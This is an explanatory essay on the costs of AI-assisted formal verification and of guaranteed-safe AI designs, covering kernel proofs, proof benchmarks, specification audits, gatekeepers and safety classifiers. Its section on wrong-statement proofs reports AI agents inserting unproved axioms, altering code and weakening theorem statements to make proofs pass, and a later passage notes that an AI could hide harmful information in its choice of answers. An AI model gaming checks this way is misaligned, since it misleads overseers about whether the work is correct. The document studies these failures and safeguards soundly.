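At $350 a line, the kernel's 8,500 lines cost about $3 million. Copies of the kernel need no new proof, so the cost is $3,000 a device over a thousand devices and $3 a device over a million. Heiser thinks only highly reusable code can justify such an effort, but adds that high-assurance software built by traditional methods costs just as much and comes with no guarantee. A customer who would have paid for such software anyway may pay nothing extra for the proof. Changes to the kernel add to the initial $3 million, because the proofs have to be updated too.

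### When every output is new

An AI system that writes a new program or plan for each request leaves its operator with little to spread the cost over. Certified image classifiers have the same problem, since every image needs its own certificate. For each output,

cost = specification + proof search + checking.

Checking a proof is usually the smallest part of the work. A checker reads the finished proof once and tests each step, so its work grows roughly with the proof's length. The prover has to search for those steps. If there are ten plausible moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and the checker follows only one. A good prover avoids nearly all the bad sequences, but it still spends time on every dead end it enters.

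Very large proofs, too, take much longer to produce than to check. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify an operating-system kernel, which took 2,153 agent-hours in total. Building and checking the finished proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

How much work a specification takes per program depends on how often people can reuse it. "The output is in order and is a permutation of the input" applies to every sorting routine. A company's rules for refunding a cancelled booking may apply to only one program, and someone who understands the rules has to decide what should happen in every case.

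Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs two hours to write and review a specification, while the search costs $1.20 and the check costs one cent. Each output then costs $201.21. The alternative is to pay $3 million once for a general program that can handle every request, with a proof like seL4's. The break-even point is 3,000,000 / 201.21, or about 14,900 outputs. Below that, writing and proving a new program for each request costs less. The prices for the expert, search and check are hypothetical, and the break-even point depends far more on the expert's rate than on the other two.

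| Prices | Cost per output | Break-even, outputs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $201.21 | 14,900 |
| Search becomes free | $200.01 | 15,000 |
| The expert needs only half an hour | $51.21 | 58,600 |
| All outputs share one specification | $1.21, plus $200 once | 2.48 million |

Free proof search moves the break-even point by less than 1%, while a shared specification moves it by a factor of 166. The comparison applies only if one general program could do the work of all the others. Often it can't, and the operator then has to prove each output separately or go without proofs.

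### The price of finding a proof

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median price of $1.20 per proof, the figure used in the example. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with an expert-reviewed specification. Its creators published it in May 2026 and tested ten models on it, with GPT-5.5 doing best. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 92% of the problems and a correct specification for 48%. Given both the specification and the code, it found an accepted proof for 14%. It produced all three from the description alone for 5%.

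Serbanuta and colleagues at the company Asymptotic translated the code and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes, and the most expensive one cost $5.67. The hardest group of problems cost only about three times as much per proof as the easiest.

A better model explains only part of the jump from 14%. GPT-5.5 had a single attempt, whereas the Opus agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean between submissions without limit. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, with up to ten attempts each. It solved 49, but only 18 on the first attempt. Easy checking therefore makes proofs easier to find, because the prover can guess, read the error message and try again.

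Much of the work doesn't need an expensive model. In a second run, the smaller GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, leaving 179 for Opus. The recorded cost fell to $643, although some sessions have no usage record. The median proof took 32 minutes.

Such results were not achievable a year earlier. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write both the code and the proof. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (the Rust verifier behind CapybaraKV) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus have automatic provers that fill in many steps, while a Lean proof has to spell out more of them. Almost two-thirds of the usable Lean tasks also came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus version, so the gap in success rates is not due to the languages alone.

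Bursuc and colleagues report progress from 68% to 96% on an older benchmark where models only fill in missing hints for Dafny's prover. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), 96% is the share of the benchmark that at least one of the tested models solved. The best single model solved about 89%.

By October 2026, two benchmarks of small Lean programs, CLEVER and VERINA, could no longer measure progress in proof writing. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first tries Lean's automatic tactics, which cost almost nothing, and calls a language model only for what they can't prove. The prices below cover the problems it solved.

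| Benchmark | Model | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | GPT-5.6-Terra | 161 of 161 | $100.20 | $0.62 |
| VERINA | GPT-5.6-Terra | 189 of 189 | $245.40 | $1.30 |
| VERINA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 189 of 189 | $80.30 | $0.42 |
| AlgoVeri | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72 of 77 | $48.20 | $0.67 |
| NTP4VC, first 300 tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 285 of 300 | $116.10 | $0.41 |

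*P³* (2026) notes that CLEVER and VERINA were designed to make a model write the specification, the code and the proof. Yao and colleagues supplied the specification and the code, so their 100% result concerns only the middle term of the cost formula. The same is true of the VeriContest proofs.

Whole repositories are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 real software projects into Lean tasks with 2,705 specifications in total. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves all its specifications. The best agent solved 27 projects when it could write the code as well as the proofs, and ten projects were not solved by any agent. The agents tended to work on each specification separately, but the hard projects needed a shared library of lemmas.

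Yao and colleagues' system tracks which lemmas support which theorems, so it can prove a useful fact once and reuse it. With the code supplied, it solved up to 26 of the 43 projects, while ordinary coding agents running the same models solved at most three. At this scale, organising the search matters more than the price of each attempt.

### Whole systems

For the kernel proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT chose xv6, the teaching system that served as a baseline for FSCQ. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and wasn't designed to be verified. The theorem covers the compiled machine code running on a detailed model of an eight-core RISC-V computer, including its disk and sudden power failures. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will respond, or that one program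 can't spy on another.

The project took 102 days from the first idea. The authors typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words, and the agents wrote almost 1.3 million lines of Rocq. About 725,000 of those lines concern the kernel itself, which is 109 lines of proof per line of source code, compared with 24 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because the proof works at the level of machine instructions. Hardly anyone will read those lines, so their number matters mainly for checking time. Writing the proof also exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

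The agents also made the proof easier to maintain. Any change to the source code moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that mention them. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times and could measure the proof repair for 25 of them. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours.

The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the authors also rented several virtual machines. But subscription prices are a poor guide to the cost of computing. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that has translated economics papers into 986,391 lines of Lean, reports that its tokens would have cost about $16,400 at OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.5, but they came with a $200-a-month subscription. At the same rates, the recorded tokens for xv6 would cost about $105,000.

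| Project | People and time | Tokens | Cost at GPT-5.5 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel proof | 2 authors, 102 days | 174.5 billion | about $105,000 |
| CompCert in Lean | 1 expert, 6 weeks | 83.5 billion | about $74,000 |
| EconCSLib | | 22.8 billion | about $16,400 |

The first two costs are rough estimates, because the projects used other models and some of their usage records are missing. In all three projects, more than 90% of the tokens were text that the models had already processed and could process again at a tenth of the normal price.

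A similar estimate for labour allows a comparison with seL4. Two people working on nothing else for 102 days spend 0.56 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, the rate implied by $3 million for 12 person-years, their labour costs $140,000. Adding the tokens brings the total to about $245,000, or $37 per line of xv6, roughly a tenth of the seL4 figure. AI lowers the cost of the reusable program as well as the one-off, and in the earlier example a fixed cost of $245,000 would reduce the break-even point from 14,900 outputs to about 1,200.

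Both comparisons favour AI somewhat. seL4's developers had to invent methods that later projects could borrow, and few teams have as much experience as the one behind the xv6 proof. The CompCert port started from a complete set of existing proofs, so its six weeks don't show how long a new verified compiler would take, though Rinard's much simpler Axon took 34 days.

Prices also vary by task. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project on the mathematics of quantum systems, proof-writing sessions cost about $8 each and $7,545 altogether. That was only 37% of the project's total cost, and much of the rest went to agents that planned and coordinated the work.

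### Proofs of the wrong statement

Wang and colleagues had agents translate CompCert's definitions and theorems into Lean. Everything compiled, but an audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had turned into "True", which has no content and can be proved in one step. Checking and repairing the definitions and statements used 59% of the project's tokens, more than twice as many as the main stage of proof writing. The team could probably have stopped reviewing sooner, since the last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third of eleven rounds.

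Agents can also cheat on the proof of a good statement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify the function that allocates files on the disk, but the function had a bug, so the proof couldn't succeed. The agent didn't notice the bug. It changed the kernel's code and covered the gap with an axiom, which is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Yao and colleagues saw coding agents add axioms and weaken theorem statements when a problem was hard. They left unsolved problems out of their cost comparisons partly because cheating takes very little work, so counting it would make the agent look efficient.

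Good tools catch most of these tricks. Ye and colleagues copy only the parts an agent may edit into a clean version of the project, and reject any proof that depends on an unapproved axiom. They also let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. A specification that is too weak still passes this test, because many programs satisfy it, including wrong ones.

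The xv6 project almost kept a theorem of this kind. The agents had proved that the file system survives a crash, but the theorem assumed that the disk went back to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't establish whether a user's files would survive. The agents had mentioned this in one of their design documents, in a long list of details that the authors hadn't read in full. The authors found out only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

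### How often AI gets the specification right

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 500 real bug reports from Python projects. In one report, a plotting library drew a histogram that ran off the edge of the chart. A correct specification must require that the chart's boundary contains every point and that each side touches at least one. Without the second condition, a program could draw an enormous chart with a tiny histogram in the middle and still have a valid proof.

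The experiment gave Claude Opus 4.8 the bug reports and compared several ways of working. A fix counted as successful if it passed the project's hidden tests.

| What the agent had | Fixes that passed |
|---|---|
| The bug report only | 85.0% |
| A specification it wrote itself, and a verifier | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the faulty code | 88.2% |
| A correct specification, and a verifier | 94.0% to 96.2% |

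The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct specification helped the agent a lot, and only part of the benefit came from showing it where to look. Specifications the agent wrote itself made no real difference. Only 56% of them passed an audit, and those that failed usually described part of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest.

The tests also passed many fixes that were probably wrong. Fixes for 85.0% of the 500 reports passed, but the share fell to 58.2% after a search for inputs on which they differed from the correct fix, a drop of almost a third. (Ma and colleagues say a quarter because they count the 26.8-point drop as a share of all 500 reports.) When the agent had a correct formal specification and had to prove its code against it, the success rate stayed at about 94%.

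The auditors in this study were language models, and Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model. The 48% score for VeriContest specifications also came from an older model, in a single attempt. Newer models would very likely do better on both.

### Will specifications stay expensive?

Bursuc and colleagues expect AI to make verified software much cheaper. They imagine compilers with verification built in as a final step, which would find mistakes and try to fix them automatically. They also imagine people writing specifications instead of programs. Within about a year, the forecast has largely come true for proofs of small programs with a given specification. A dollar per proof is less than most companies pay a programmer to review the same code.

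Even in that future, people still write the specifications. Whether AI can write them too is disputed, and Ma and colleagues call it the open problem. Serbanuta and colleagues don't know how far the prices they report carry over to their customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

Models may improve more slowly at writing specifications than at writing proofs. A proof can be reliably checked within minutes, so the model can try again if it fails. There is no such check for whether a specification matches what someone has in mind. Heiser says that seL4's confidentiality and integrity proofs rule out many mistakes in its specification, but that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it.

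Partial checks exist and take little effort. Serbanuta and colleagues ran their translated specifications on the benchmark's test cases, where a specification has to accept the right answers and reject altered ones. Ma and colleagues required that the old, faulty code fail to meet the new specification, which would have caught many empty ones. But Ma and colleagues built their specifications using the correct fix, and the translated specifications had an original to match, while someone with a new request has neither.

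The cost also depends on what a person has to read. The xv6 proof contains about 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions and the definitions they use. The authors could review most of these lightly, because a serious mistake in one would usually break the proof of the final theorem. The final theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and a standard model of the processor, all of which have to be right. At 100 lines an hour and $100 an hour, reading the 4,627 lines once would cost about $4,600, more than the authors paid for the Claude subscriptions that produced the proof.

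## What guaranteed-safe AI would have to pay for

Most of the proofs described so far concern what a program does with its inputs. Researchers who propose guaranteed-safe AI want guarantees about what happens in the world after an AI system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds such a guarantee from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that holds if the world model is right.

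Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid. The specification might require that the chance of any line overheating in the next hour stays below one in a million. The world model describes how currents and temperatures respond to switching, demand and weather. Before each change to the grid, the verifier calculates an upper limit on the chance of overheating, and the change goes ahead only if that limit is below one in a million. A component that blocks unapproved actions is called a gatekeeper. The AI system itself can remain a black box.

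Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

| Component | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models fully audited by human experts | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
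| Specification, 0 to 7 | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier, 0 to 10 | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proved limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier can stop at any time and report how much remains unexamined. A level 9 verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. Ordinary testing, including automated attacks on the system, reaches level 5 at most.

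### What the proponents say about cost

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such systems could be feasible "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". They don't quantify what the guarantees would require. Their main argument is that developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, but can reuse a specification and a verification method. Similarly, the effort that went into seL4's proof is spread over many devices. Reuse should also work for the grid, whose physics and safety limits stay the same when the operator installs a newer AI system. But the verifier still has to check every action, and reuse doesn't reduce that work.

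In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. They note that a proof checker can be very simple, and cite one with 300 lines of Python. They also expect that most deployed systems would be ordinary verified code rather than neural networks. AI would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would turn them into that code.

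They don't expect this conversion to reduce performance. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and a trained network is only one of many ways to run the same calculation efficiently. That may be true of speed, but ordinary code can be as hard to verify as the network, for example if it just multiplies its inputs by the network's billions of weights. A verifiable version needs a structure that people or tools can reason about, and nobody has found one for a model as capable as today's leading language models.

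In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, calls replacing general AI with verified software "uncompetitive". Hatfield-Dodds doesn't expect explicit software to beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

Tegmark and Omohundro would accept a high price. They ask whether ensuring human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, and note that the world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023. They would also make the guarantee compulsory, much as governments require drug companies to prove a drug is safe before selling it. If every developer had to pay for proofs, none could gain an advantage by skipping them.

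Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m into a programme based on these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it. One of its original aims was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, but Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international consensus on this has become less likely.

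AI also advanced faster than the programme had assumed. ARIA moved the £18m it had set aside for training specialised AI models to tools that let general AI agents produce proofs and formal models. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. Without a rule that binds everyone, companies will adopt guarantees only where they are worth the cost. Ammann names balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials as areas where the benefits could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

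### Designs with a measured precedent

The proposals combine several kinds of protection, and earlier sections give measured costs for something similar to each.

| Design | Closest measured case | Main cost in that case | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved software around an AI model | seL4 and verified cryptography | Little or no speed, but years of waiting for features | A proved system for the large computers that run leading models |
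| Proofs attached to AI-written code | VeriContest and the xv6 kernel | About a dollar per small proof, plus the specification | Proofs about what the code causes outside the computer |
| Certificates on the network itself | Certified image classifiers | 9 to 20 percentage points of clean accuracy at the radii tested | Certificates for the behaviour of a leading language model |
| A gatekeeper that checks each action | Rules for AI agents | Milliseconds per action | Checks that predict an action's physical or social effects |

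Verified software around a model has the best record. Ammann cites a US defence research programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. An operator could isolate an AI model on seL4 so that its messages can leave only through the gatekeeper. The message tests suggest that this would add very little delay. But leading models run on many processors, while seL4's proofs cover only one core, so for now the precedent applies better to a small controller than to a data centre.

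AI-written proofs about code have recently moved beyond small exercises. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Some specifications are fairly easy to get. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to translate programs from C to Rust, with a proof that the new program behaves like the old one. The old program supplies much of the specification, although its programmers may not have intended everything it does.

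Hatfield-Dodds thinks reasoning about a network's weights is hopeless, even when the model has only a few billion parameters. LipNeXt, the largest certified image classifier described earlier, has up to two billion parameters, so size alone doesn't rule out a certificate if its designers constrain the network from the start. But LipNeXt's certificates cover only small changes to an image. Guaranteed-safe AI doesn't depend on such certificates, because a gatekeeper can check a system's actions without examining its weights.

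Existing rules for AI agents check only the action itself. The gatekeeper for the electricity grid would also have to predict what the action will cause, so it would need a world model.

### The world model

Nobody knows what it would take to build a verified model of the physical or social world, because nobody has built one on the scale these proposals need. The closest measured cases are the disk model used in crash-safety proofs and the model of an eight-core computer used for xv6, both of which describe machines that engineers designed to follow written rules.

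Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have built models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where the surroundings are known or controllable. They doubt that people could do the same for human users or the world economy. AI would have to help write those models, and experts would have to audit them. They expect that a more ambitious option, proving that a model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, would require immense amounts of computing.

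In the blog post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann quotes the critic Andrew Dickson's objection that proofs will cover at best "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann also quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its onboard software was free of certain design errors, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that someone would still have to show that a world model matches reality. If they are right, most of the work would go into making the model trustworthy, and only a small part into the proof.

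Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if the danger starts at 60. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can really happen and some things that can't. Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but adding three simulated springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simple model can be useful, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because nobody proved a limit on the model's errors and a missed ball only loses a point.

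The model has to be more reliable the longer the guarantee lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. Reaching 99% over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about 0.00001, a hundred times lower.

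Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees could still be useful, and they are easier to prove. But they don't reduce the total risk on their own, since a hundred guarantees of 10 steps each also give 37% over 1,000 steps. The operator needs a monitor that detects when the model's predictions start to fail and a safe way to stop relying on the model.

One design that Ammann describes uses an advanced controller and a simpler backup. At each step, the gatekeeper checks whether the backup could still return the system to safety if the advanced controller ran for two more steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over. With this design, the gatekeeper only has to look a short way ahead. But someone has to build and verify the backup, and the system performs no better than the backup while it is in charge. On a power grid, having a backup might mean keeping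 extra power stations running. For a system answering open-ended questions, the only obvious backup is to refuse.

Ammann mentions one kind of proof that holds however long the system runs. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles. If a controller halves an error x at each step, x² becomes x²/4, which is smaller unless x is already zero. This inequality proves that the error shrinks towards zero. For complicated systems, AI can search for a suitable function, and the checker only has to confirm that it works.

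### What a refusal costs

Let c be the cost of generating one output, v the cost of checking it and r the share of outputs that the gatekeeper refuses. If the system keeps trying until an output passes, and every attempt has the same chance, it needs 1/(1 − r) attempts on average. The cost per accepted output is therefore

(c + v)/(1 − r).

With c = 1, v = 0.5 and r = 0.2, this is 1.5/0.8 = 1.875, an overhead of 87.5%.

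| Checking cost, v | Share refused, r | Cost per accepted output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.50 |
| 0 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 3.75 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 2.63 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.14 |

When the gatekeeper refuses 60% of outputs, halving the refusals saves more than cutting the cost of each check by 90%. Refusals add more than checking does when r is greater than v/(c + v), a threshold of one third when c = 1 and v = 0.5.

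The formula assumes that another attempt might succeed, but for some tasks the gatekeeper may be unable to approve any output. Suppose a company has 100 harmless tasks, each worth 10, and an attempt costs 1. Without a gatekeeper, it earns 1,000 and spends 100, leaving 900. Now suppose checking each attempt costs 0.5 and the gatekeeper can never approve 20 of the tasks. If the system tries each task once, the company earns 800 and spends 150, leaving 650. Of the 250 lost, 50 comes from checking and 200 from the abandoned tasks. If each task were worth 100, checking would still cost 50, but the abandoned tasks would cost 2,000.

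Overapproximation causes this kind of loss. The true chance that a line overheats might be one in ten million, but if a conservative model gives an upper bound of one in 100,000, the gatekeeper has to refuse a safe action.

Dickson doubts that anyone will build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine. Ammann replies that the proof doesn't require simulating the whole human body. The machine could reject any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells, but this rule would also block some helpful gene therapies. Ammann suggests preparing antibodies against the dangerous proteins and rejecting only the sequences for which no antibody works. That would lower r but require a large store of antibody designs, the means to produce them wherever patients need them, and a system that watches for outbreaks. Ammann accepts that this is beyond current capabilities.

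Another safeguard could cause even more refusals. A very capable AI system might hide harmful information in its choice between several acceptable answers. Ammann proposes proving that an answer is the only correct one, so that the system can only give it or decline. A strict version of this rule would allow the system to sort a list of numbers, which has only one correct result, but would exclude most programming, because even a sorting program can be written in countless ways. Ammann would also accept a looser rule that limits how much choice the system has.

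Some loss of ability may be unavoidable. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can have all three properties. The definitions are strict, though, and a system that failed at one obscure task a person can do would not count as generally intelligent. The theorem doesn't measure how much useful work a company would lose.

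Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It fits grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists already understand well. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work people could formally verify. Nobody has measured that fraction, though it probably matters more to the safety tax than the speed of the checks. Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to broad coverage, but each new area would need its own model and specification, so the work of building them would be spread over fewer uses.

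The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to help with proofs but much less with models and specifications, and thinks those are the harder part. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and specifications and find mistakes in them, while people check the results. In measurements so far, AI agents have done much better at proofs than at specifications, which fits Dickson's ordering.

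### An unproved safeguard in use

Companies already use gatekeepers that have no proofs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

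*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that reduces both drawbacks. It first uses a probe, a simple formula that takes almost no extra computing because it is applied to numbers the main model has already calculated. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. The table compares this system with the team's version of the earlier design and with two intermediate steps.

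| System | Computing relative to earlier design | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The newest system adds about 0.8% to the model's computing, if the earlier design in this comparison added 23.7%. The team measured the system's refusal rate by running it in the background on real traffic for a month ending on 1 January 2026. The new design accounts for only part of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the team's own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

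The gatekeeper formula gives a cost of about 1.24 per accepted output for the first version and about 1.01 for the newest system. The classifiers can miss harmful answers, and nobody has proved a limit on how often they do. But a company that is free to choose will compare a proved gatekeeper with a safeguard like the newest system, which adds about 1% to its costs. A grid operator might pay far more for a proof, because one missed failure could cut off a city's power. A chatbot maker has less reason to pay for a proof, and Ammann doesn't expect to be able to offer it one.
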